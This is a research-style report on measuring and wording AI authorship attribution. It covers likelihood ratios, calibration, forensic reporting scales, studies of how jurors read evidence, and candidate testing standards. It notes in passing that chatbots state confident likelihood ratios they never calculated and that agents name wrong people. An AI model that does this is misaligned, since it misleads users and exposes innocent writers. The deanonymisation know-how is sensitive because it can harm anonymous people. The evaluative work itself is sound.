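A Tippett plot shows the LRs themselves along the horizontal axis, usually on a logarithmic scale. The curve that rises to the right gives the share of same-author pairs with an LR no higher than each value. The curve that rises to the left gives the share of different-author pairs with an LR at least that high. In the four-pair test, the different-author curve is at 50% at an LR of 10, so half the innocent people in the test would have faced evidence at least that strong.

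The plot also provides a simple check. If LRs of 1,000 or more are at least 1,000 times as common among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs, they can't occur in more than one in 1,000 different-author pairs. A higher share means the system is overstating its evidence.

### LambdaG and its fifteen collections

Clues about subject matter can easily be mistaken for style. A program that counts four-character strings may treat "f th" as evidence of grammar, as in "if the", when it comes from "grief therapy". *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2026) describes LambdaG, a method designed to avoid this by masking the words that carry the topic. "The cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N", with N for a noun and V for a verb.

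The method then builds a simple statistical model of the suspect's grammar, which predicts each word or symbol from the ones before it. It builds as many as 100 more models from random samples of other people's sentences. If the suspect's model gives "over" a 4% chance at that point in the sentence and the other models give it about 1%, that word favours the suspect as the author by a factor of four. LambdaG combines these factors for every word in the disputed text. An analyst can see which words produced the result, which would help if a judge wants an explanation.

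The raw result looks like an LR but can't be used as one. Its Cllr was above 1 on all twelve collections of texts that Nini and colleagues tried. The most likely reason is that the method treats each word as independent evidence, so a habit that appears twenty times counts twenty times. One raw score would have given an LR with more than a thousand digits.

Logistic regression fixes most of this but needs extra texts by known authors. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) tests two corrections that don't need those texts. The Square Root Correction divides the raw score by the square root of the number of words in the disputed text. The Hapax Correction multiplies the raw score by the share of words that occur only once, so a repetitive text gets a weaker LR. (Words are counted in the masked text, and punctuation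 marks are included.) Both were tested on fifteen collections. The table shows Cllr for six of them, with the raw scores from Nini and colleagues.

| Texts | Raw LambdaG | Logistic regression | Square Root Correction | Hapax Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Blogs | 2.97 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 2.03 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
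| Yelp reviews | 1.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Academic papers | 18.04 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The Hapax Correction beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests, with each collection weighted equally, and often came close when it lost. Barlow and colleagues admit they can't fully explain why it works. An analyst who uses it doesn't have to collect texts to train the calibration, but still has to collect texts to check it, since the researchers say each new kind of case needs its own validation.

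For comparison, the best combination in the Japanese blog study scored 0.32. The good results here are about as informative as a system that always gave an LR of 4 to 6 in the right direction, and the poor ones are close to useless. Some texts will give much higher LRs, but with 100,000 possible authors, even an LR of 100,000 would mean only a 50% chance that the suspect wrote the text.

Error counts show a similar pattern. If an LR above 1 is counted as support for common authorship, calibrated LambdaG was wrong on 7 of 156 different-author pairs of chat logs (about 4%) and 322 of 1,331 different-author pairs of news articles (about 24%).

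### How much text, and how many other writers

The methods work much better on longer texts. On work emails, with about 9,500 words per side, the Hapax Correction reached a Cllr of 0.05. On tweets, both corrections stayed at 0.39 or below with only 500 words of the suspect's known writing. But on text messages with about 100 known words, the Hapax Correction scored above 1 and the other two methods above 0.9. Nearly every word in such a short sample occurs only once, so the correction has little information to use. A system that reports an LR for a two-line review therefore needs to be tested on reviews of that length.

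The system also needs text from enough other writers to show what is common. Barlow and colleagues had only 40 training pairs for the work emails and 60 for the tweets, and logistic regression occasionally scored above 1 on both, even with quite long texts. In experiments with Amazon reviews, when a system drew on only five authors for each stage, its Cllr could differ by more than 100 from one random choice of authors to the next. With 30 or 40 authors, it did about as well on average as with 720. Most of the variation between random choices was in the calibration, not the ranking.

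The other writers should also write a similar kind of text to the suspect's. Nini and colleagues tried every pairing of their twelve collections. Accuracy fell only slightly when they used Yelp reviews as the background for Amazon reviews, but it fell by 0.27 when they used academic papers as the background for chat logs. No mismatch pushed the calibrated Cllr above 1, which suggests that a poor choice of background more often makes LambdaG less informative than misleading. But Ishihara and colleagues' word-counting system did score above 1 with the wrong background reviews.

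### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayes' rule, the formula that multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio (LR), applies to one person's beliefs. Under the rule, a juror multiplies their own prior odds by their own LR. The rule does not require the juror to use an expert's LR. An expert's LR depends on choices the juror might not share, such as which other sources to consider and what mathematical curve to fit to the data.

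Lund and Iyer use simulated fingerprints to show the problem. They scored 10,000 pairs from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers, and no different-finger pair scored above 36. For a score of 37, the data contain no different-finger pairs to divide by, so any finite likelihood ratio (LR) comes from the curve the analyst chose. Lund and Iyer propose that experts start with strict assumptions, relax them step by step, and report the range of LRs at each stage.

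Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, argue that this is a straw man because nobody has ever proposed that jurors must adopt an expert's likelihood ratio (LR). The expert explains how they reached the number, the other side cross-examines them, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts the number. Gittelson and colleagues also argue that an LR describes what the expert knows, so it has no true value to be uncertain about. Calibration and validation studies can still show whether an expert's numbers are appropriate.

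This seems a fair answer for a courtroom, but it works much less well for a chatbot. An employer who reads an LR on a screen has nobody to cross-examine and may not know what assumptions lie behind it. Both sides agree that the assumptions should be open to examination. When they aren't, Lund and Iyer's worry about borrowed numbers applies in full.

In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal went further than either side and held that experts should not use LRs outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical basis. A footwear examiner had calculated an LR of about 100 from the pattern, size and wear of a pair of trainers, but told the jury only that there was "moderate" scientific support for a match. His report left out the figures behind that phrase. The court thought the data on shoes too uncertain, and it quashed the murder conviction.

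Authorship evidence might struggle to meet that standard. But Gittelson and colleagues reject the idea that likelihood ratios belong only where there are enough data for a precise calculation. An expert who gives a purely verbal opinion still has to consider how probable the evidence would be under each explanation, and they fear that experts who can't calculate a ratio will feel free to skip that step. Banning the number doesn't remove the guesswork and may make it harder to see.

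### Someone else, but who?

The denominator of an LR is the probability of the evidence if someone else wrote the text, which depends on who else might have written it. Suppose a review's phrasing fits the suspect perfectly, but also fits one in 1,000 adults and one in 20 software engineers. The LR is 1,000 if the alternative author is a member of the general public, and 20 if it is another engineer.

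If the employer knows that one of 50 engineers wrote the review, the prior odds are 1 to 49. A likelihood ratio (LR) of 20, calculated against the other engineers, then gives the suspect about a 29% chance of being the author. But an employer who combines those odds with the LR for the general public will get 95%. That result is wrong because the odds and the LR, though each correct for its own population, describe different populations.

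Lund and Iyer's version of the formula averages over all the other possible authors, weighted by how likely each was beforehand. If the only real alternative is a friend who writes just like the suspect, the LR is close to 1, however unusual their shared style is. Claude faced this problem with writing by Kelsey Piper's friends.

Gittelson and colleagues think the alternative explanation determines which population the suspect should be compared with, and that the expert should ideally settle that explanation with both sides before testifying. A chatbot's user rarely gives an alternative explanation, so a likelihood ratio from a chatbot means little unless the chatbot also describes the population it compares the suspect with.

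Even then, analysts must choose how to build different-author pairs. They can compare the disputed text with other people's known writing, or the suspect's writing with other people's texts. Barlow and colleagues warn that the two methods can give systematically different likelihood ratios, and that there is little evidence on which is better for authorship.

### When the clues choose the suspect

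A web agent makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If 10 million people could have given an anonymous interview and its details fit only four of them, an agent that finds one of the four has a 25% chance of being right.

The formula gives the same result if the user applies it once. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999,999, and the details fit the suspect and only three of the other 9,999,999 people, so the LR is about 3.3 million. Multiplying gives odds of 1 to 3. But suppose the agent reports that it has narrowed the field to four people and that the details in the interview support the suspect with an LR of 3.3 million. A user who starts from the four people and multiplies by the LR again will get odds of more than a million to one.

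The details that narrowed the field to four people have already been used as evidence and can't be counted again. The search itself doesn't weaken the evidence, just as a DNA match isn't weaker because it came from a database.

One remedy is to search with some clues and keep the rest for the comparison. An agent could find candidates from a text's content, and a method like LambdaG, which masks the content, could then compare the style. The two kinds of clue still aren't fully independent, since people in the same job may write alike. The LR for style should therefore compare the suspect with other people who fit the content, such as scientists in the same small field, rather than with the general public. This will usually lower the LR, and the analyst may struggle to find enough writing by such people.

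When a system searches tens of thousands of accounts, the highest LR may also lie beyond anything in the data used to calibrate the system, like the fingerprint score of 37.

### A number in words

A chatbot can write that the evidence is "1,000 times more likely" if a certain person wrote a text, even if it has calculated neither probability. Even scores calculated from an explicit ratio of two probabilities can be misleading, as raw LambdaG scores were on every collection.

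A tester could still treat a chatbot's number as a score and calibrate it like any other. Lund and Iyer suggest that a program's likelihood ratio may work as a score that separates true matches from false ones, even if nobody can take it literally.

To find out what an agent's LRs mean, a tester would need texts that resemble the real cases and whose authors are known. For each text, the agent would give one LR for the true author and one for another person, without being told which was which. A good choice for the other person is whoever the agent picks when the tester hides every page about the true author, since a random stranger would be too easy to rule out.

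Suppose a test has 1,000 comparisons with true authors and 1,000 with wrong people, and the agent gives an LR of about 100 to 50 of the true authors and 10 of the wrong people. That answer is five times as common for true authors, so the agent's 100 corresponds to a measured LR of 5. The tester can repeat this for other values, calculate Cllr on fresh texts by other writers, and draw a Tippett plot. Checking large LRs requires a large test. To show that no more than one wrong person in 1,000 gets an LR of 1,000 or more, the tester would need about 3,000 comparisons with wrong people, none of which produced an LR that high.

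A check that takes much less work is to ask for the LR twice, mentioning only the second time that the employer already suspects this person. The suspicion belongs in the prior odds, so the LR for the writing should stay the same. If it rises, the agent has mixed the suspicion into its answer, and an employer who relies on that LR will count the suspicion twice.

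## What words should a system use when it thinks it has found the author?

A system gives its user the result of its calculation as a sentence. Forensic examiners have had to word such sentences for over a century, and for most of that time they used the word "match".

*After Uniqueness* (2018), a history of forensic opinions, describes how examiners took every source to be unique and so concluded that two clear patterns that matched must come from the same source. They could then tell a jury that a print came from the defendant "to the exclusion of all others". But they used "match" to mean both that two patterns looked alike, which an examiner can see, and that one person had made both, which an examiner can only infer.

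Web agents can create the same confusion. In Lermen and colleagues' example of a successful run, the last step is to check that the candidate matches every claim drawn from the interview, but several people might match them all.

### From certainty to support

American experts also used to testify "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". The phrase came from courts and lawyers, and scientists don't normally use it outside legal cases. According to the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016), it has no scientific meaning. No field has agreed how certain "reasonable" is, so each witness decides. The commission, which advised the US Justice Department, voted 86% to 7% to recommend dropping the phrase. That September the Attorney General told the department's laboratories and prosecutors to stop using it unless a judge or the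 law required it.

The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020), which now governs the department's fingerprint examiners, goes further. It bars them from claiming absolute certainty or a zero error rate, saying "individualized", or ruling out every other source in the world. They may not cite the number of comparisons they have done as a measure of their accuracy, and they may give a numerical probability only if they have suitable data.

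The department removed the most extravagant language, but an examiner can still announce a "source identification", meaning that two prints came from the same finger. Under the rules, this is an opinion that the probability of different sources "is so small that it is negligible". That is a claim about who left the print, not about the strength of the evidence. The rules don't require the examiner to mention any measured error rate.

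In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) instead asked its examiners to report how strongly the findings support one explanation over a stated alternative. Examiners first settle on a likelihood ratio (LR), the measure of evidence from the previous section, and then choose the phrase that matches it. The first two columns below give the guideline's example scale. The other two use the odds formula to show what each phrase would mean for a named author if every possible author were equally likely before the evidence was considered.

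| LR | Support for the first explanation | Chance the named person wrote it, of 50 possible authors | The same, of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Weak | 4–17% | 0.002–0.01% |
| 10–100 | Moderate | 17–67% | 0.01–0.1% |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | 67–95% | 0.1–1% |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | 95–99.5% | 1–9% |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | 99.5–99.99% | 9–91% |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Over 99.99% | Over 91% |

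The guideline also offers a second set of phrases, from "slightly more probable" to "exceedingly more probable", that describe how probable the findings are instead of how much support they give. ENFSI treats the boundaries between phrases as rough, since an LR of 999 is hardly different from one of 1,001. It wants a laboratory to use one scale for every kind of evidence, so that "strong" means the same for glass as for DNA.

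As the last column shows, "strong support" is compatible with a 99% chance that the named person didn't write the text. The scale is working as intended, because it measures only the strength of the evidence. But an employer who reads "strong support for Smith as the author" will probably think it means that Smith is likely the author.

Under another of ENFSI's rules, an examiner who can't formulate an alternative explanation can't assess the value of the findings, and should make clear that they aren't reporting that value. This rule would stop many chatbots from saying how strongly their findings point to an author, because they don't know who else might have written the text.

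### How people read the phrases

Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, tested the American phrases on 1,252 people recruited online. Each read about a robbery, most with one of 15 versions of a fingerprint examiner's testimony, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the defendant was to be the robber. The average was 3.16 without fingerprint evidence. Plain statements of a match raised it to 4.38 and embellished ones to 4.45, which is no real difference, even though one embellished statement put the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint at one in 10 to the 86th power. "Reasonable degree of scientific certainty" did not raise the ratings more than "matched" did.

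The examiner's admission that the print could have come from someone else had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 3.50, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the average without fingerprint evidence. In a second study, with 689 people, the examiner either called the chance of error "infinitesimal" or said that examiners do sometimes make mistakes and that this could be one. The averages were 5.41 and 4.91, against 3.30 without the evidence. The admission reduced the evidence's effect by only about a quarter in this study, so the first result probably overstates how readily people disregard a match.

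These results suggest that banning boastful phrases changes little unless the examiner also talks about error. But the participants already trusted fingerprint evidence (93% in the first study believed that everyone's fingerprints are unique), and wording may matter more for a method they have no opinion about. Garrett and Mitchell describe earlier research on bite marks in which people found "matched" and "consistent with" more persuasive than "probable" or "reasonable scientific certainty", although experts rank those phrases the other way round.

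People are also poor at distinguishing between degrees of strength in evidence. Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018), in *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, found that people gave about the same weight to an unqualified identification as to a strong statistical statement. They gave less weight to weaker statistics, but otherwise barely distinguished between match probabilities.

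*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers in which lay people received likelihood ratios (LRs). In many of the experiments, participants gave their odds of guilt before and after the evidence. Someone who moves from 1:4 to 2:1 has multiplied their odds by eight, so their effective LR is 8, whatever the expert reported. Effective LRs were nearly always too low. When the reported LR was one million, the median effective LR was often below ten.

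In one experiment, likelihood ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect as each other, and the effects of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 were also similar to one another. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people have one response to small numbers and another to large ones, and that the change happens somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, three steps of the ENFSI scale, from "moderately strong" to "very strong", may sound alike.

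Some of this caution could be reasonable. Many of the studies asked about guilt, which depends on more than who left a trace, and participants may not have believed the expert. In a 541-person experiment reported in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (2015), participants gave the same likelihood ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from a shoeprint. How much weight readers give a chatbot's "strong support" may therefore depend partly on what they already think of chatbots.

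### When weak support counts against a claim

Words at the bottom of the scale can have the opposite of their intended effect. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, ran two experiments with students and online recruits as mock jurors. When an expert gave an LR of 4.5, the jurors thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, as they should. When an expert called the same evidence "weak or limited" support, they thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than they had before hearing it. Over half of the participants reacted this way, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*.

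A follow-up with 404 people compared ways of presenting weak evidence. Morrison and colleagues report that 64% of those who got only the phrase took it as evidence for the other side. The share was 32% among those who could also see the whole scale, 13% among those who got a number instead of the phrase, and 38% among those who got a mark on an unnumbered line.

The likely reason is that people expect an expert to mention the best evidence there is, so "weak" sounds like an admission that the case has failed. In a note to its scale, ENFSI warns that readers may take weak support for a claim as support for the alternative, and tells examiners to add an explanation where that could happen. SWGDAM, a working group of US DNA laboratories, recommends never giving the phrase without the number.

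Giving people a number can lead them into the prosecutor's fallacy of ignoring the prior odds. In the 541-person experiment, 86% of those given a likelihood ratio accepted at least one fallacious restatement of it, compared with 26% of those given a phrase. Another study found a much smaller gap, with 93% and 84% respectively failing to spot the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues think participants may simply have agreed with any statement that resembled the testimony. When people had to give their own odds, far fewer committed the fallacy.

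Explaining the LR doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 experiment with video testimony, 13% of the people who heard an explanation committed the fallacy, against 17% of those who didn't. After excluding answers that could have been right by accident, 7 of the 232 people who heard the explanation used the LR correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't hear it. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't show which format is best. None of the 17 papers tested ENFSI's second set of phrases, which express how much more probable the findings are.

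### "Investigative lead"

Face recognition software compares a photo with a database and returns the closest faces. Police departments that use it have tried calling the chosen face an "investigative lead", a label that describes how to use the result instead of how strong it is. Officers may look into the person but shouldn't arrest them on that basis alone.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested a man in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* that June. A state police examiner had run a still from the shop's security video through face recognition, which returned the man's driving licence photo. The resulting report carried a warning in capital letters that it was "not a positive identification" but only an investigative lead. The police then put his photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security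 contractor for the shop, who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked him, and the police got an arrest warrant.

He was the wrong man. When the police questioned him, he held the still up beside his face to show the difference, but they kept him for about 30 hours in all.

This could happen without anyone ignoring the label, because the line-up looked like the further investigation that the label called for. But the software had chosen him because he resembled the man in the video, and then someone who had seen only the video confirmed the resemblance. The line-up therefore reused the evidence behind the software's match. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to stop making arrests based on a face recognition result alone or on a line-up that directly follows one. That rule is better than the label because it specifies which kind of follow-up is not enough.

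For anonymous writing, the equivalent of the line-up is reading the named person's blog to see whether it sounds like the text. It probably will, so an employer told to treat the name as "a lead only" could check it this way in good faith and become more certain. The system could usefully warn that a similar style, job or home town is not independent evidence if the system used it to find the person, but that a record of who had access to the account might be.

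### A name with reasons attached

A language model that names an author also gives a fluent case for the name, whereas a face recognition system returns a photo. The experiments on how such explanations affect people's trust use factual questions, not authorship, but their results are discouraging. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers from a model, with or without supporting details. The details made people rely more on the model whether its answer was right or wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

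Wording can help as well as harm. When Steyvers and colleagues changed a model's explanations so that their tone reflected its internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better. How much this helps depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In Desai and colleagues' tests, hesitant wording would have improved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's answers, but in Claude Fable 5.2's answers it might have led readers to dismiss names that were mostly right.

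Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers linked to sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Sources may not help much with authorship, because an agent that has picked the wrong scientist can still link to a real web page full of matching details.

Inconsistencies look more promising, since they exposed two wrong names in the interview test by Lermen and colleagues. A long list of supporting reasons alone is closer to advocacy than to evidence, so a system could also be required to list whatever doesn't fit the person it names and to report how many other people it checked against the same details.

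### Four reports of the same result

Suppose an anonymous review accuses a company of faking safety records. Forty-six former employees knew enough to write it, and no prior evidence points to any one of them. A well-calibrated system compares their writing with the review and gives Avery a 40% chance of being the author, Blake 15%, Casey 10%, Drew 5%, and the other 42 people 30% combined. It could report this in four ways.

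| Report | What it invites the manager to do | Innocent people named, on average |
|---|---|---|
| "Avery wrote this." | Act against Avery | 0.6 |
| "Avery, 40%." | Treat Avery as the main suspect | 0.6 |
| "Avery 40%, Blake 15%, Casey 10%, Drew 5%, none of these 30%." | Look into all four | 3.3 |
| "The writing is about 30 times more probable if Avery wrote the review than if another former employee did." | Combine this with other evidence about Avery | 0.6 |

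The bare name is the worst option, because the manager can't tell this result from one in which the system was 99% sure. A chatbot also gives just the name by default, if it answers at all.

With the percentage added, a careful reader can at least see that Avery probably didn't write the review. But the screen shows no other names for the remaining 60%, so a manager who wants an answer may take 40% as a good start. The figure also holds only if the manager knows nothing else about Avery.

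The ranked list gives the most information about the system's uncertainty, and it guards against fixing on one person too early. Its last entry, "none of these", matters a great deal. If the manager learns that Blake, Casey and Drew couldn't have written the review, the chance that Avery did rises to 57%. Without that last entry, the manager would conclude that Avery must have written it.

The list is also the most dangerous for bystanders. At most one of the four people on it wrote the review, and there is a 30% chance that none did. Over a hundred such cases, bare names would point to 60 innocent people and ranked lists to 330. Each of the 330 faces less suspicion, which is some protection if the manager has to justify a dismissal, but hardly any if the manager can quietly decline to give a reference, because the manager loses nothing by turning down all four. A low rank doesn't keep anyone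 safe either, since Brandon Mayfield was fourth on the FBI computer's list.

A test that counts a list as a success whenever it includes the author would miss all of this. Here the list would succeed 70% of the time and the bare name 40%, but the list would also name more than five times as many innocent people.

Only the statement of evidence strength lets the manager factor in what they already know. If the odds that Avery was the author were 1 to 45 beforehand, an LR of 30 gives the 40% above. If separate evidence had already raised those odds to even, the same LR would give 97%. But a manager who commits the prosecutor's fallacy will get 97% in both cases. And if the manager had never thought of Avery until the system produced the name, this statement exposes Avery just as much as the bare one.

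So the wording depends on what the manager asked. If the manager asked the system to find the author, it should say that it can't identify anyone, because its best candidate probably isn't the author. If the manager already suspected Avery and asked about the writing, the system should give the fourth report and state what follows from it: "This is moderate support for Avery as the author. If any of the 46 could equally well have written it, Avery probably didn't." The second sentence gives the result of the prior-odds calculation that nearly everyone in the experiments got wrong. This wording would need testing on actual managers, because some may think "moderate support" and "probably didn't" contradict each other.

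## Which reporting standards are on offer, and how do they compare?

No organisation appears to have proposed a standard for reporting how well language models name anonymous writers. Forensic linguists would be the obvious people to write one. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) argues that authorship methods need measured error rates for courts to accept them, and suggests that professional bodies such as the International Association for Forensic and Legal Linguistics could set out best practice.

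Each research team chooses its own measure. Lermen and colleagues mostly report recall at a fixed precision, Desai and colleagues report accuracy, Zhang and Zhang use F1, and Ko and colleagues count the identities they could confirm. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* gives the share of suspect lists that include the true author, along with the lists' average length. A reader can't convert one of these measures into another without the underlying counts.

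Even a single paper can apply different standards to similar errors. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models can tell AI-written text from human writing. They argue that a detector needs a false positive rate near zero, because wrongly accusing a human writer is far worse than missing an AI-written text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. But when they asked models to name a text's author, they told the models to guess and used accuracy as the headline figure, although a wrong guess can name someone who had nothing to do with the text.

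Several existing standards, written for other uses, could be adapted for attribution. A good attribution standard would require testers to report wrong names separately, include writers the system can't find, and show precision for different values of π, the share of queries that can be matched. It would also require them to test calibration and match the test to the conditions of use, and it would specify the wording of the output.

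### Measures from privacy research and biometrics

Recall at a fixed precision is the easiest to adopt because privacy researchers already use it. It lets them compare matching systems at the same level of reliability, but a test can meet this standard without including any writers who can't be found. The standard also doesn't suit the web agent that Lermen and colleagues tested, because they couldn't adjust its precision.

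Biometrics researchers have more experience with people who aren't in the database. The field has an international standard for performance tests, ISO/IEC 19795, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition software. Both treat a search for someone who isn't in the database as a separate case.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, applied this approach to anonymous writing. They tested whether an AI company could identify users from their prompts alone when a service passes on the prompts without revealing who wrote them. Some users had earlier conversations on file under their own accounts, and others did not. The detection and identification rate is the share of users on file whom the system correctly identifies from at least one conversation. The false acceptance rate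 is the share of users not on file for whom the system wrongly declares a match at least once, so it is an FPIR counted by user instead of by text.

At a false acceptance rate of 10%, the system identified 50–75% of about 30 software developers on file, but at most about 10% of a larger group of ordinary chatbot users. In the larger group, it was therefore no more likely to identify a user on file than to wrongly match one who wasn't. Even at the developers' identification rates, if only one user in ten were on file, the system would correctly identify 50 to 75 of every thousand users and wrongly match 90.

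Pham and colleagues report the false acceptance rate alongside the success rate in their abstract, so readers can do this calculation themselves. But their measures leave out one kind of false attribution, because a user on file counts as identified if the system correctly attributes one of their conversations, even if it attributes the others to the wrong people. A standard for attribution would therefore need to add the false match rate (FMR), which measures how often matchable queries get a wrong name.

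### Forensic standards

ISO 21043, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a standard for forensic work as a whole. Morrison, Elliot and colleagues explain in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* that its five parts cover vocabulary, the handling of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. Parts 4 and 5, on interpretation and reporting, came out in June 2025. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025) applies to every forensic discipline, whether an opinion comes from human judgement or a statistical model.

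Part 4 distinguishes investigative interpretation from evaluative interpretation, which is roughly the difference between asking a system who wrote a review and asking how strongly the writing points to Avery. Experts may give likelihood ratios or categorical opinions, and ISO includes example scales of phrases for information only. Part 5 requires reports to be clear, complete and impartial, and ISO also covers the review of case records. Both parts would help a company decide what its system should tell a user. They are much less useful to a researcher with 338 test results, because they cover an expert's opinion in a case, not how often a system is wrong.

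The 2021 consensus on forensic voice comparison, which has 13 authors and seven further supporters, is more demanding. It addresses whether a system is good enough for its output to be used in a particular court case. Morrison and colleagues recommend that an expert first state the competing explanations, the population the unknown speaker might come from, and the conditions of the recordings. The expert should then test the system on pairs of recordings that resemble those in the case, from speakers whose voices were not used to build the system. The report to the court should include a Cllr, a Tippett plot and a description of the test data. In it, the expert should also disclose that they used personal judgement to decide whether those data were similar enough to the case.

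Under the consensus, experts also should not run the system on a case if they can't find suitable test data or if the test results show poor calibration. If they do run it, they should compare the result with the range seen in testing. If the likelihood ratios in the test ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case produced 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would treat that as a probable mistake. An employer could apply the same check to a chatbot's claim that a match is "a million times more likely".

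Most of this carries over from voices to texts, and *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* already sets the same requirements for case conditions and relevant data. But the consensus explicitly excludes investigative uses, which include most of what a web agent does. Its pass mark is also lenient for a search. Any well-calibrated system with a Cllr below 1 passes, because several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. LambdaG would be under that limit, with its logistic regression score of 0.89 on academic papers. A court may have other evidence to combine with such a weak result, but someone who has just asked a chatbot for a name may have none.

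### General guidance on AI tests

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three sections, which cover setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), evaluators should quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each test item, and qualify their claims.

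The Princeton researchers found that the draft doesn't cover asking a system how confident it is and comparing its answer with the results, an omission that matters a great deal for attribution. They also warn that mistakes in an answer key distort measurements of calibration more than measurements of accuracy. For instance, an agent will look overconfident if it confidently finds a correct account that the answer key omits.

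In a related report, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. GLMMs can account for similar results among texts by the same writer, so they would suit a test like the one with 398 reviews by six people.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and gives advice to outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The paper recommends making test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical, and suggests keeping test questions or answers private so that models can't learn them in training. But it excludes tests of agents, refusals and how a model is inclined to behave,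 as well as the interpretation of results, and these areas include most of the difficult questions about attribution.

Some of its advice could increase the number of false attributions in a test. To measure the upper limit of a model's ability, an evaluator may adjust the prompt to reduce refusals. That makes sense for a mathematics test, where a wrong answer harms nobody, but when Desai and colleagues demanded a best guess at who wrote peer reviews, nearly all the extra names were wrong. An evaluator who follows this advice should therefore also report results for the prompt ordinary users are likely to use.

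*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another NIST draft from that August, instead introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own needs. It covers agents, and a tester could use it to plan an attribution test but would still have to choose the measures.

### The comparison

The table compares the candidate standards on six questions. A dash means the question is outside the standard's intended scope.

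| Candidate | Wrong names reported separately? | Writers who can't be found? | Results across π? | Calibration tested? | Matches conditions of use? | Wording fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at fixed precision | No, but readers can calculate them | Optional | Optional | No | Optional | No |
| Open-set measures from biometrics | Only for people not in the database | Yes | No | No | Depends on the test data | No |
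| ISO 21043, Parts 4 and 5 | – | – | – | – | – | Partly, with optional scales |
| 2021 voice consensus | Yes, as high likelihood ratios for different speakers | No, it compares pairs and doesn't search | No, the court supplies the prior odds | Yes, and experts stop if it fails | Yes, and experts stop if they can't | A number, with no set phrases |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft and the international network's guidance | Only if evaluators publish item-level results | – | – | No | Yes, where practical | Qualified claims about the test, but no wording for individual results |

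None of these standards would be enough alone, but they complement each other fairly well. A tester could take the non-matchable queries from biometrics and the rules on calibration, conditions and stopping from the voice consensus. No row in the table requires precision to be reported at different values of π, but the tester could calculate it with the formula Lermen and colleagues use. The wording would need more work, since even ENFSI's scale of support doesn't give the probability that the named person wrote the text.

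### A one-page report on the Hacker News test

The web agent's test on Hacker News users shows what such a report would look like. The entries come from the published results, and the 95% intervals use Wilson's method.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A web-search agent |
| Version, prompts and tools | CANNOT FILL: withheld to prevent misuse |
| Texts | Summaries of users' posts, without names, links or handles |
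| Source of the true answers | LinkedIn profiles that the users had linked themselves |
| Candidate pool | Anyone with a trace on the web; size unknown |
| Matchable queries | 338, each from a different user |
| Right names | 226 (recall 67%, interval 62–72%) |
| Wrong names | 25 (FMR 7.4%, interval 5–11%) |
| Nobody named | 86, with no separate count of refusals |
| Unexplained | 1 |
| Precision if every query is matchable | 90% (interval 86–93%) |
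| Non-matchable queries | None |
| FPIR | CANNOT FILL: the test had no non-matchable queries |
| Precision at other values of π | CANNOT FILL: it depends on the FPIR |
| Calibration | CANNOT FILL: the agent gave a name or gave up |
| Kinds of people wrongly named | CANNOT FILL: no breakdown published |
| People the result applies to | Hacker News users who had made their identity public |

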